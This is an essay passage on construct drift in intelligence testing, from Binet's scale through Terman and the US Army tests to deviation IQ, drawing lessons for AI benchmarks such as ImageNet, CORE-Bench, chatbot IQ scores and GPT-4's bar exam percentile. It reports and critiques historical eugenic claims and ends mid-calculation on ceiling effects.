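Construct drift is a change in what a score is taken to mean, or in what it actually reflects, while the test keeps its name. American psychologists kept the name Binet-Simon and changed most of the rest:

| | Items | People tested | Meaning of a low score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binet and Simon, 1905–1911 | 30 tests, later regrouped by age | Paris pupils and hospital patients | The child is behind at present | Ordinary or special class |
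| Goddard, from 1908 | Binet's tests with small changes | Residents of an institution, then pupils and young offenders | A lasting defect, usually inherited | Classification and custody |
| Terman, 1916 | 90 tests, many of them new | 905 "unselected" children aged 5 to 14, and some adults | Low original endowment | School placement, hiring and custody |

Henry Goddard directed a research laboratory at the Training School in Vineland, New Jersey, an institution for people then called feeble-minded. He heard about the 1905 tests on a trip to Brussels in 1908 and began using them when he got home. He thought the age scale was "too easy, too simple" and put it aside for some weeks, but changed his mind when it sorted the children at Vineland much as the staff did from experience. This agreement was reasonable evidence that the scale could help classify residents, but not evidence about the cause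 of their disability. Binet had designed the scale to replace this sort of staff impression.

Most Americans got the scale in a much shortened form. Goddard condensed the 90-page paper of 1908 to 16 pages, and by 1916 his laboratory had distributed 22,000 copies of the pamphlet and 88,000 record forms. The full translation, by his colleague Elizabeth Kite, did not come out until that year. Goddard regretted the delay because he thought the pamphlet had led critics to misunderstand Binet. The pamphlet must have misled some users too, because it left out most of Binet's discussion of how to interpret the tests.

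The mildest category, for which Goddard's laboratory coined the word "moron", also lost its social meaning. Binet and Simon had tied it to a person's circumstances, so a peasant who managed well in the country might count as feeble-minded in the city. They proposed their adult cut-off only for working-class people in and around Paris. American testers treated the category as a fixed range on the scale and applied it to very different people. Goddard supervised tests of 100 children from the juvenile court in Newark and classified nearly half of them as feeble-minded. His staff later tested immigrants at Ellis Island.

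Goddard's best-known evidence for heredity was the family he called the Kallikaks. He traced 480 descendants of a Revolutionary War soldier and a supposedly feeble-minded woman he met in a tavern, and counted 143 of them as feeble-minded. Among 496 descendants of the same man's marriage to a woman "of good family", he counted none. Many of these people could never have taken the test because they died before the scale existed. The two branches also differed in wealth and schooling, and a family tree can't separate the effects of those differences from those of heredity.

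### Terman's Stanford revision

Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, presented his revision of Binet's test in *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1916). It has 90 tests, including 16 alternates, compared with 54 in Binet's last version. It extends to "superior adults" and expresses the result as an IQ. The new tests include repeating digits backwards, explaining fables, and a vocabulary list that runs from the eight-year level to the top of the scale.

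In 1911 Binet dropped several tests because they depended too much on teaching. Terman brought back counting one's fingers and recalling a passage one has read as regular tests, and writing from dictation, naming the days of the week and giving one's age as alternates. With these tests and the vocabulary list, many of his items depended on things children learn at home or at school. Such items can still be useful for ranking children who have had similar opportunities, but they were a poor choice for supporting Terman's claims about inborn ability, which were stronger than Binet's.

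He wrote that tests had revealed vast differences in children's "original mental endowment", and that about 2% of pupils would never develop beyond the level of an average child of 11 or 12. The book's editor, Ellwood Cubberley, wrote that the tests could predict a pupil's future mental growth. Binet and Simon had said of a backward child's future that "one knows nothing of that", and had called for research on it. The age scale was only eight years old in 1916, so nobody could have followed a tested child into middle age.

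Psychologists later found that children's rankings on such tests become fairly stable during the school years, so Terman was partly right about permanence. But a stable ranking does not show that the differences are inborn, or that better teaching would have left the scores unchanged.

Terman wanted to use the tests on a scale that Binet had only imagined. He recommended testing every child who was failing and every child who got high marks easily, and basing promotion mainly on intelligence. Some of this was meant to help children whom schools overlooked, such as a boy of seven and a half who scored above the 12-year level but whose teacher and parents had noticed nothing unusual. Terman also predicted that testing would put tens of thousands of mildly disabled people under the "surveillance and protection of society" and reduce the number of children they had. He advised large employers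 to hire a psychologist to screen out unfit applicants. Yet just before giving this advice, he wrote that researchers would have to follow thousands of tested children into work before it was clear what scores meant for different occupations.

Terman concluded that all feeble-minded people were at least potential criminals, citing surveys that classified between 16% and 50% of prisoners and reform school inmates as feeble-minded. Surveys of people in custody cannot support this conclusion, because they leave out everyone with a low score who never broke the law. He also judged it reasonably certain that half or more of a group of 564 prostitutes were feeble-minded. He had no test results for them and relied on facts such as that only 3% had gone beyond the fifth grade. Poor schooling is not the same as low intelligence, which is why Binet and Simon had tested Germaine.

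### ImageNet and claims about general ability

AI benchmarks also began with practical purposes. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces them to the 1960s, when customers ran the same programs on several computers to decide which to buy. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted what became known as the common task framework, in which everyone trained their programs on the same public data and a referee scored the results. A good score meant that a program was good at a particular job somebody wanted done. Raji and colleagues argue that researchers later stretched this method to cover "general" abilities that no particular job defines.

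One of their two main examples is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from 2009. A program names what is in each photograph, and its answer is correct if it matches the label. ImageNet had 20 times as many categories as the most popular earlier collections and 100 times as many images. Its creators said it offered "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". One of them, Fei-Fei Li, later called large-scale object recognition the "north star" of computer vision. Others went further and treated rising ImageNet scores as a sign of progress towards general-purpose AI. Raji and colleagues cite a 2018 example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

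Each of these readings needs different evidence. The score shows how well a program labels ImageNet's photographs. To show that it can recognise the same kinds of objects elsewhere, researchers have to test it on new photographs. Neither test shows that the program can do anything except label pictures.

Sutskever's reading may still have been right about the field. The neural networks that did well on ImageNet belonged to a family of methods that later worked for language and much else. An ImageNet score was a clue to which methods were promising, but it would have been a mistake to treat it as a measure of a program's general intelligence.

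The comparison with Binet is imperfect because the two main examples, ImageNet and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), were ambitious from the beginning. MMLU is closer to Binet's case, since other researchers made the claim that it measured general intelligence. New benchmarks also often reuse old items, as Terman's test reused Binet's. Reuse saves work, but evidence that the items served their original purpose doesn't automatically show that they serve the new one.

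Raji and colleagues think that no dataset could measure general ability. Their title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world, and finds that the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Taken literally, this objection would rule out every test, because every test has a limited number of questions. Their stronger objection is to how researchers choose the questions. They found that "general" benchmarks often consist of whatever tasks were easily available, with no theory of the ability being measured. They also cite the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that years of competition to best classify irises and mushrooms seemed to have had no effect on botany or mycology.

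Binet had little theory to guide his choice of tests either, but he could check them against children's ages. Children become more capable as they grow up, so he could discard a test that ten-year-olds passed no more often than six-year-olds. AI developers have no equally good check. Newer and larger models usually do better on a benchmark, but developers may have trained them on more material resembling its questions, so a rising score is weaker evidence that the benchmark measures general ability.

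## The US Army tests of the First World War and their aftermath

Binet's and Terman's tests required an examiner to sit with one person at a time. In 1917, after the United States entered the First World War, the psychologist Robert Yerkes and a committee that included Goddard and Terman wrote a test that hundreds of men could take at once. They wanted to help the Army find recruits who might make good officers and those who would not cope with training. By early 1919 they and their staff had tested about 1.7 million men.

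### Alpha and Beta

Men who could read and write English took a test called Alpha, and the others took Beta, which had no written questions. Most camps sorted the men by asking whether they could read a newspaper and write a letter home, but some also required a certain number of years at school. According to *Stephen Jay Gould's Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019), 483,469 men took Beta.

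Alpha had eight subtests, and one examiner could give it to 200 men at a time. Carl Brigham, a psychologist who had helped revise the tests, reproduced them in a book that later became notorious. These items come from Brigham (1923), in *A Study of American Intelligence*:

- **Oral directions:** Cross out the number 3 if 4 is more than 2, unless 3 is more than 5. The men heard the instruction once and had ten seconds to carry it out.
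- **Arithmetic:** If 4 men take 3 days to dig a 120-foot drain, how many men would it take to dig it in half a day?
- **Number series:** Write the next two numbers after 3, 6, 8, 16, 18, 36.
- **Information:** Is Crisco a patent medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food product?

Beta had seven subtests, including tracing a path through a maze, counting the cubes in a drawing and adding the missing part to a picture. The examiner explained each one in mime. An assistant at a blackboard worked through sample problems without speaking, and in one maze he went down a blind alley so that the examiner could shake his head and correct him. Orderlies then walked around the room saying "Do it" and "Hurry up" to men who hadn't started.

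The examiners added up the points and converted the total to a letter:

| Grade | Alpha (out of 212) | Beta (out of 118) | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 135–212 | 100–118 | 4.5% |
| B | 105–134 | 90–99 | 9% |
| C+ | 75–104 | 80–89 | 16.5% |
| C | 45–74 | 65–79 | 25% |
| C− | 25–44 | 45–64 | 20% |
| D | 15–24 | 20–44 | 15% |
| D− | 0–14 | 0–19 | 10% |

These grades made little difference to most soldiers. About 5% of the men scored so low that they were supposed to have an individual examination, and most of those who had one went on to regular duty. According to Warne and colleagues, the Army discharged 0.50% of all the men tested, sent 0.64% to manual labour units and sent 0.61% to battalions for extra training. It discharged nobody on a test score alone, though a low score sometimes blocked a promotion. Some commanders ignored the grades, and others used them to spread high and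 low scorers evenly across their units.

### Zero scores on Alpha

The psychologists gave both tests to a special group of 1,047 men born in English-speaking countries. Brigham lists how many of them scored zero on particular subtests:

| Subtest | Men who scored zero | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha: arithmetic | 66 | 6% |
| Alpha: practical judgment | 163 | 16% |
| Alpha: number series | 244 | 23% |
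| Alpha: analogies | 284 | 27% |
| Beta: cube counting | 54 | 5% |
| Beta: maze | 19 | 2% |

Critics in the 1920s pointed out that zero was the most common score on six of the eight Alpha subtests. A man could score zero because he couldn't read the questions, because he could read them but didn't understand what to do, or because he understood but guessed. On the 40-question subtest that asked whether two words meant the same or the opposite, the examiners subtracted wrong answers from right ones, so a man who marked "same" every time scored 20 − 20 = 0. On that subtest, 393 of the 1,047 men scored zero or one.

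The psychologists knew that men could fail a test because of its instructions. In the first version of the number series test, the examiner told the men that each number was "gotten in a certain way from the numbers coming before it" and gave two examples. Many men did not understand. The final version had simpler wording and four examples, and the examiner paused after each one. Even so, 244 men scored zero. Brigham considered this reasonable because he thought understanding the task took considerable intelligence. But if failing to understand the task counts as a lack of intelligence, low scores can never be evidence that the instructions were confusing.

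Nearly all the same men scored above zero on Beta's maze, so most of those who had zeros on Alpha could do some kind of test. But the psychologists had deliberately made the maze easy to get everyone started. We therefore can't tell from the comparison how many of the Alpha zeros came from misunderstanding and how many from difficulty.

The Army's safeguard was to retest men with low scores. Those who scored low on Alpha were supposed to take Beta, and those who scored low on Beta were supposed to see an examiner individually. Men who failed Alpha often did much better on Beta. But the camps were short of rooms and examiners, so some men with low scores were never retested.

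### Gould's criticism and the 2019 replication

Stephen Jay Gould, a Harvard palaeontologist, attacked Beta in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), which also argued against the general factor of intelligence. He thought the pictures that the men had to complete assumed an American upbringing, since the missing parts included a bowling ball and the horn of a phonograph. He wrote that the instructions must have left most of the men confused or terrified. When he gave Beta to 53 of his own students, only 12 finished the subtest that involved replacing digits with symbols. He concluded that it was ludicrous to believe Beta measured intelligence.

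Warne and colleagues gave Beta to 205 psychology students at a Utah university with open enrolment. They disliked Gould's book and knew that this might bias them, so they registered their planned analyses after collecting the data but before looking at the results. They first predicted that their students would do at least as well as Gould's Harvard students, but only 14% earned an A, compared with 58% at Harvard. Total scores correlated at 0.38 with self-reported college admission scores and 0.14 with self-reported grades, and their reliability was only 0.49.

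Both experiments are weak evidence about the men tested in 1918, because college students can read and have taken tests for most of their lives. The Army's own records are better evidence, and they mostly support Warne and colleagues. Beta scores correlated 0.81 with Alpha scores and 0.73 with Stanford-Binet scores. Gould had also objected to the subtests that used written numbers. But in two samples of draftees, the factor behind those subtests correlated 0.975 with the factor behind the rest, which would be surprising if written numbers had confused many of the men.

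Gould also made mistakes with the documents. He attributed a complaint about overcrowded testing rooms to a camp's chief tester. It came from an officer who did no testing, and it was the only unfavourable report among 14 from that camp. He wrote that vast numbers of men had earned zeros, but only 4% scored below 10 on Beta as a whole.

Some of his objections hold up better. Examiners explained the test's purpose to men taking Alpha but not to men taking Beta. Because camps sorted recruits differently, comparisons between camps are unreliable, as Warne and colleagues accept. The evidence on immigrants is mixed. Among white draftees with an eighth-grade education, the median Beta score was only 1.9 points higher for those born in the United States than for those born abroad. But a 1921 study of an Army education programme found that many foreign-language speakers learned more than their Beta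 scores had predicted.

The Army's records show that Beta ranked men much as other tests of the time did, but not why their scores differed. Beta scores correlated at 0.55 with years of schooling, which could mean that abler boys stayed in school longer, that school raised their scores, or both.

### The "mental age of 13"

After the war, psychologists converted the Army results to the Stanford-Binet scale and got an average mental age of 13.14 for 93,955 white draftees. Popular writers, including Lothrop Stoddard, who put the figure at about 14, treated the average as a discovery about Americans' intelligence. Even Brigham wrote of this interpretation that "nothing could be more ridiculous". The conversion had compared the draftees with a standard set by about 82 fourteen-year-olds who happened to take the test in California.

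The journalist Walter Lippmann took up the same point in six articles for the *New Republic*. Lippmann (1922) wrote in *Debunking Intelligence Experts* that the average adult cannot be less intelligent than the average adult, and that claiming otherwise was like saying the average mile was three quarters of a mile long.

Terman's (1922) reply, *The Great Conspiracy*, was mostly sarcastic but made one good argument. Psychologists had also given the Army tests directly to large groups of schoolchildren, and on every test the average draftee scored lower than the average fourteen-year-old, so the result did not depend on a few Californians. This made the comparison meaningful, as Terman argued, but Lippmann was still right that it didn't mean what Stoddard thought. A man with an adult mind may well do worse at school-like puzzles than a fourteen-year-old who is still in school.

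Lippmann and Terman also argued about time limits. Lippmann said that the Army could have doubled the number of A men by allowing more time, so the figure of 4.5% did not measure how many Americans were talented. Terman answered that when 510 men took the test with both normal and double time, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.965. This did not address Lippmann's point, because a high correlation means that the men stayed in nearly the same order, but their scores could all have risen. Scores did rise with double time, from an average of 6.32 to 9.85 on the practical judgment subtest, and with a fixed cut-off more men would have earned an A.

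Lippmann mistakenly thought that the psychologists had designed the test to produce 5% A men, because they had set the time limits so that no more than 5% would finish. But a man could get an A without finishing, since it took only 135 of the 212 points. Lippmann's conclusion still holds, because someone had to choose that cut-off.

Terman conceded that the tests measured native ability "plus other things", and that nobody yet knew the proportions. Lippmann worried that tests could give children a permanent sense of inferiority. Terman thought this was absurd because, in his view, testers didn't use the tests that way. But six years earlier, he had wanted schools to base promotion mainly on test results.

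Edwin Boring, a psychologist who had analysed the Army data, cautioned in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that some of the Army's surgeons were good at their work despite low scores.

### Brigham's book and his retraction

In the Army data, immigrants who had lived in the United States for more than 20 years scored as well as men born there, and the more recently a group had arrived, the lower it scored. This could mean that people did better on the tests as they got used to American life, or that each wave of immigrants was less intelligent than the one before. The Army's official report left the question open.

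Brigham chose the second explanation. He argued that if language and schooling were responsible, Alpha scores should have risen with years of residence and Beta scores should not, but both had risen equally. This argument assumes that American schooling and habits did not affect Beta scores, which is what he needed to prove. Although he admitted that he was a novice in anthropology, he then estimated how much "Nordic", "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" blood each European country had, and used these guesses to turn national average scores into racial ones. He concluded that the Nordic race was superior to other Europeans and to Black Americans, and he called for selective immigration and for steps to stop "defective strains" from having children.

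Yerkes wrote in the foreword that the book presented "not theories or opinions but facts". This suggests that Yerkes, at least, was not careful about such conclusions, although Warne and colleagues think the Army psychologists tended to be.

Other psychologists and educators were much more critical. Boring had helped Brigham with the manuscript, but he wrote in his review that Brigham was probably wrong and that nobody should recommend legislation based on such data. William Bagley found that men from states with more efficient schools had higher Alpha scores. Immigrants from countries that enrolled more of their children in school also scored higher. As with Beta scores and years of schooling, these correlations don't show which factor caused the other, but they fit an explanation that Brigham had dismissed. The Black educator Horace Mann Bond warned in 1924 that such test results had become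 material for propaganda. His review appears in Facing History and Ourselves' *Challenging Racist Assumptions*.

In 1930 Brigham retracted his conclusions and described his study as without foundation. He had come to think that the Army subtests measured different things, so their total was not meaningful. He had also come to think that it was wrong to compare people on tests in a language they had not grown up with. By then he had led the development of the SAT, the American college admission test that students first took in 1926. History News Network points out that the SAT later helped many of the immigrants and minorities he had wanted to exclude get into college.

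### The dispute over the 1924 Immigration Act

In 1924 Congress cut each country's annual quota from 3% to 2% of the people from that country living in the United States. It also changed the year of the count from 1910 to 1890, before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived. The psychologist Leon Kamin argued in 1974 that intelligence testers had helped bring about these changes. Gould agreed, writing that the debates in Congress "continually invoke the army data".

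The best-known evidence against the testers is Goddard's study of immigrants at Ellis Island in New York. He classified 87% of the Russians he tested as feeble-minded, along with 83% of the Jews and about 80% of both the Hungarians and the Italians. Snyderman and Herrnstein's *Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924* explains that he tested 178 passengers from steerage, the cheapest class, after leaving out everyone who seemed obviously normal or obviously feeble-minded. He stated that the study did not estimate the proportion of feeble-minded people among immigrants in general, and he thought poor surroundings were a more likely cause than heredity. But he also wrote that the true figures for steerage passengers would be only slightly lower, so later readers who misused his results had some basis in what he wrote.

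Snyderman and Herrnstein then searched the records of Congress. The Act does not mention intelligence or tests. In more than 600 pages of floor debate, they found one exchange about the Army results, in which one congressman cited the results and another disputed them. No leading tester gave evidence. When a lobbyist praised Brigham's book to a Senate committee, the chairman replied that ancient Athens, which was not Nordic, had produced the highest achievements of human intellect.

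This is strong evidence that Gould was wrong about the debates, but weaker evidence that the tests had no influence, because politicians don't always say where they got their ideas. Snyderman and Herrnstein also admit that their search of the committee hearings was incomplete. They argue that most testers did not see their results as a case for restricting immigration, yet they quote Terman calling in 1922 for a minimum mental standard for immigrants. In *Brains and the immigrant*, written soon after the Act, the anthropologist Melville Herskovits blamed the new laws on deductions from the tests.

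The campaign to restrict immigration, however, was much older than the tests. King's *A Less Intelligent Class* traces it over almost five decades, through literacy tests and a large official inquiry into immigration. The Army data gave some supporters a scientific-sounding reason for what they already wanted, but Congress would probably have passed a similar law without it.

### Low AI scores caused by the test

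AI systems can also get a zero for reasons unrelated to their ability. The prompt may be unclear, the software needed for the task may not run, or the grading program may reject a correct answer because of its format. In a small example of this, Li and Ni found that a model's score recovered when they presented the same examples differently.

A larger one comes from CORE-Bench, which gives an AI agent the code and data behind a scientific paper and asks it to reproduce the results. *CORE-Bench is solved* (2025), by Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, reports that in late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard agent software and 78% with Anthropic's own, Claude Code. Correcting grading errors by hand raised the score to 95%. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives an example of the benchmark's rigid grading: an answer of 96.12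 was penalised because the correct answer was listed as 96.124991. Better elicitation therefore accounted for 36 of the 53 points gained, and better grading for the other 17.

AI evaluators can read a log of what the model did and see whether it misread the task, ran into broken software or got the answer wrong, whereas the Army's examiners had only a marked sheet of paper. But people look harder for faults when a score is disappointing, and the Army likewise retested only the men who did badly. Retesting only low scorers raises the average even if nothing was wrong with the first test, because some of them were unlucky and tend to do better on a second try, while lucky high scorers keep their scores.

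Brigham's claim that understanding the instructions is part of the ability makes more sense for some AI tests than others. A company that wants software to fill in forms has good reason to count a wrongly formatted answer as a failure. There is no good reason to do so when testing whether a model could help a determined criminal, because the criminal would fix the format.

The Army psychologists warned that their test "was not prepared for civilian use", and Lippmann quoted the warning against people who were using the test to judge the nation. An AI benchmark can also be used for a purpose it wasn't designed for. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face-recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Clearview AI, a company that sells face recognition to police, adapted this test using 834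 American legislators and told police departments that its product was 100% accurate, as BuzzFeed News reported in 2020. The ACLU objected to the comparison. Legislators have clear official portraits and many other pictures online, where Clearview collects its photographs. A police officer deciding whether to buy the software needs to know how well it identifies a stranger from a blurred image, and how often it names the wrong person when the right one isn't in the database.

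## From mental age to deviation IQ

A mental age shows that a child is a year behind, but not how serious the delay is. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age, and Terman later multiplied the result by 100 to get rid of the decimal point:

IQ = 100 × mental age / actual age

*How To Calculate IQ* (Warne, 2025) explains that a person's mental age is the age at which the average person performs as well as they do. A four-year-old with a mental age of three has an IQ of 75, and a ten-year-old with a mental age of nine has an IQ of 90. Stern wanted these results to differ because a year is a quarter of a four-year-old's life but only a tenth of a ten-year-old's. But this makes a child's IQ hard to interpret over time. A child who stays one year behind goes from 75 at age four to 90 at age ten without catching up. If the child's IQ stays at 75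 instead, the gap grows from one year to two and a half over the same period.

### Where the quotient breaks down

A quotient means the same thing at every age only if the spread of mental ages grows in proportion to age. On the 1937 revision of Terman's test, the Stanford-Binet, it didn't. The standard deviation of the quotients was about 12.5 points among six-year-olds and about 20 among twelve-year-olds. If the scores follow a bell curve, this has large effects:

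| | Age 6 | Age 12 |
|---|---|---|
| IQ of a child two standard deviations above average | 125 | 140 |
| Share of children with an IQ of 130 or more | 0.8% | 6.7% |

A girl who kept the same rank among children of her age would have gained 15 points between six and twelve, and her parents might have thought she was getting cleverer. A school that required an IQ of at least 130 for a special class would have admitted one in 120 six-year-olds and one in 15 twelve-year-olds.

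The quotient stops making sense for adults. Performance on these tests rises quickly in childhood and levels off in the teens, while actual age keeps going up. Someone with a mental age of 16 would have an IQ of 100 at 16, 50 at 32 and 25 at 64, even if they gave the same answers each time. Terman avoided this by counting everyone over 16 as 16. But by that rule the average white draftee of 1918, with a mental age of just over 13, had an IQ of 82, so Lippmann's objection that the average adult cannot be below average still applies.

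High scores are also a problem for mental age. If average performance stops improving at 16, the average person never reaches a mental age of 19. In 1926, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone called the concept a failure. He pointed out that it had two definitions that generally give different numbers: the age at which a given score is average, and the average age of the people who get that score.

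### Wechsler's replacement

David Wechsler, who had tested recruits for the Army in the First World War, became chief psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, where he needed a test for adults. The scale he published in 1939 did away with mental age. It compared each person with others in the same age group:

z = (person's score − average of the age group) / standard deviation of the age group

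IQ = 100 + 15 × z

Suppose a woman of 30 scores 62 points on a test, and people her age average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Her score is 1.2 standard deviations above that average, so her IQ is 118, higher than about 88% of her age group. A man of 70 also scores 62, but his age group averages 42 with the same standard deviation. He is 2 standard deviations above average, so his IQ is 130, higher than about 98% of his age group.

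The standard deviation of 15 is a convention. It puts about half of all people between 90 and 110, which kept the new scores close to the ones people were used to. The Stanford-Binet switched to the same method in 1960 but used 16, so someone two standard deviations above average had an IQ of 130 on Wechsler's test and 132 on the Stanford-Binet. Both publishers kept the name IQ, although the score was no longer a quotient. A twelve-year-old with a quotient of 140 in 1937 would have had a deviation IQ of about 130 on Wechsler's scale for the same performance.

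Deviation IQ solved the problems with the quotient. An IQ of 130 now meant roughly the top 2% at any age, and psychologists could compare a child's standing at six and at twelve. They could also test adults without inventing mental ages for them.

The drawback was that the number no longer referred to any particular tasks. A child who scores 100 at both six and twelve has learned a great deal in between, but the score doesn't show it. The woman of 30 and the man of 70 solved the same number of problems, but their IQs are 12 points apart. An examiner using Binet's scale could say that a child did what most seven-year-olds do, and list the tests the child passed. A deviation IQ is a rank within a norm group, and it also depends on when the publisher tested that group, because norms go out of date.

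### Ranks and standards

Psychologists call a score of this kind norm-referenced. The alternative is a criterion-referenced score, which shows what a person can do. The American psychologist Robert Glaser introduced the term in the early 1960s. The "criterion" is a defined standard of performance, not the later outcome that a test is supposed to predict. In a driving test, for example, a learner who safely performs the manoeuvres on the examiner's list passes, however many other learners passed that week.

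Whether a norm-referenced or criterion-referenced score is better depends on the decision. A college with 100 applicants and 10 places needs a ranking. A hospital that wants to know whether a nurse can calculate a dose needs a standard, since the best of ten nurses may still get it wrong. But a criterion-referenced score depends on where somebody sets the pass mark and on how well the tasks on the test represent the ones outside it.

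The usual benchmark score, a percentage of correct answers, compares the model with an answer key rather than a norm group, so it looks criterion-referenced. But we can infer what a model can do from a score of 80% on a mixed collection of exam questions only if the questions represent a defined set of tasks. Bean and colleagues found that many benchmark builders simply used the questions that were available.

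### IQ scores for chatbots

The best-known human-normed scores for AI come from Tracking AI, a website run by the American journalist Maxim Lott. According to a Chinese news report, NetEase's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), he gives more than 30 models the Norwegian Mensa society's online test every week and averages the last seven results. People taking the test have 25 minutes to solve 35 puzzles. In each, they must find the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing piece. The puzzles are public and models may have seen them in training, so Tracking AI also uses a second, unpublished set.

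Lott explained his scoring in *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024). Mensa Norway gives an IQ of 85 for 13 correct answers and nothing lower. He noticed that each further answer near that point was worth three IQ points, and extended the scale downwards at the same rate. Random guessing then comes out at 63.5. The scores that 网易 lists for the top of the scale, 148 with one mistake and 151 with none, fit the same straight line:

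IQ = 46 + 3 × number of correct answers

This amounts to assuming that the average person gets 18 answers right, with a standard deviation of five. The highest score Mensa Norway reports to people is 145, which corresponds to 33 correct answers. Tracking AI's scale extends above and below the range Mensa Norway reports.

In July 2026, several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the unpublished set, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). They were the first models to pass 130 on it, and Claude 5 Fable came next with exactly 130. A person who scores 136 is 36/15, or 2.4, standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than 99.2% of people.

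Journalists have been careless when converting IQ scores to percentiles. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* says that a score of 136 is above 98% of humanity. 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026) says that about 1% of people score 130 or above, but the bell curve gives 2.3%.

By September 2026, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had perfect scores on their last seven attempts at the public test. That gave them an IQ of 151, which about one person in 3,000 would reach on a bell curve. This result comes from the public puzzles, so it can't be compared directly with the 136.

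### Whose norms, and what they predict

A deviation IQ places a person among people of the same age who took the same test under the same conditions. A chatbot has no age group, and it often doesn't take quite the same test. Lott began putting the puzzles into words in 2024 because GPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly but misread the pictures. He tried to describe each puzzle so exactly that a clever blind person could draw it. GPT-4 couldn't be scored with pictures, but it got 85 with words. The descriptions probably also make the puzzles easier, since they name the shapes and positions that a person has to notice. This matters less now, because the version of GPT-5.6 that looked at the pictures also scored 136.

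SupportPlan's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* reports that the makers of the unpublished set designed it to be as hard as the Mensa test. Confirming that the two are equally hard would require giving both to a large sample of people. On the public scale, two puzzles that turn out easier than intended would add six points to a score.

CryptoSlate reports that when OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the model scored 136 on the public puzzles and 116 on the unpublished ones. Among people, a score of 136 is in the top 1% and 116 is in the top 15%. Contamination is an obvious explanation for the gap, but it could also arise if the public puzzles were easier. Testing a few hundred people on both sets would help separate the two explanations.

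Even with perfect norms, it would be unclear what a score of 136 predicts for a machine. The score is informative in people because those who do well on pattern puzzles tend to do well at school and at many kinds of work. The same may not be true of chatbots. A clinical psychologist saw an early sign of this in 2023, after giving ChatGPT the verbal parts of a standard adult test for Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*. ChatGPT had a verbal IQ of 155, by 网易's account, but it failed a riddle that asked for the name of the father of Sebastian's children, which nobody would expect of a person with that score. Current models are far better, and one riddle is thin evidence.

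Researchers could check whether models with higher scores on the unpublished puzzles also write better software or make fewer factual errors. They would need to control for model size and release date.

The scores are more useful for tracking change. If the unpublished puzzles and the scoring stayed the same, the rise from o3's 116 to GPT-5.6's 136 means models got better at this kind of puzzle in just over a year. But the number of correct answers would show the improvement just as well, and Lott himself recommended it to readers who wanted "a more concrete metric".

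Trends in IQ points are also easy to misread. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) projects scores from both the public and the unpublished tests into the future. But IQ points are based on rank, so the same gain in points can mean passing very different numbers of people. Going from 100 to 115 means passing 34% of the population, while going from 130 to 145 means passing about 2%. Extending such a trend to 200 would imply a rank of one in about 76 billion, when only about 8 billion people are alive.

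### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The choice of norm group caused a public dispute in 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the American licensing exam for lawyers. Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, two law professors who studied the model's performance, put its score at 297, near the 90th percentile (ABA Journal, *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*).

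Martínez (2024), in *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4’s bar exam performance*, traced that percentile to people who sat the exam in Illinois in February. Most law graduates take the exam in July, and many of those who sit it in February have already failed once. They score much lower than test-takers in general. He then compared GPT-4 with other groups. The last column of the table converts each overall rank to the IQ scale with Wechsler's formula, only to show how far the choice of group can move a normed score:

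| Comparison group | Overall percentile | Essay percentile | Same overall rank on the IQ scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90 | | 119 |
| July test-takers | 69 | 48 | 107 |
| First-time test-takers | 62 | 42 | 105 |
| Those who passed | 48 | 15 | 99 |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. The last step is so large because everyone who fails the exam scores below GPT-4. Of 100 people sitting the exam for the first time, for example, 62 score below GPT-4. If 27 of the 100 fail, removing them leaves 73 people who passed, of whom 35, or 48%, score below GPT-4.

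Katz and Bommarito rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. His case against the February group is strong, because few people who hear "top 10% of test-takers" would imagine a group of people who had failed before. It is harder to say which group should replace it. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, he favours first-time test-takers, or those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with a lawyer. A law firm deciding whether to let a model draft documents would want the comparison with those who passed. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, a comparison with people who have no legal training would be more useful, but those people don't sit the exam.

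The bar exam also has a fixed pass mark, which doesn't depend on the choice of comparison group. GPT-4 scored 297, above Arizona's mark of 273, which was among the highest in the country. Martínez questioned how the researchers had graded the essays, so the 297 may be too high. But even if GPT-4 did pass, that wouldn't show it could do a lawyer's job. States set the mark for people who have usually spent three years at law school, and rely on that training to cover much of what the exam leaves out.

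## Measuring exceptional ability when the test is too easy

GPT-4's bar exam result looked too good because it was compared with weak test-takers. A test can also hide how good someone is if its questions are too easy. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect. When many test-takers score at or near the maximum, it is harder to tell them apart.

Suppose a person would get 97% of all questions of a certain kind right, and a test contains 100 of them. The typical error in the score, from the luck of which questions are on the test, is

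√(0.97 × 0.03 / 100) = 0.017

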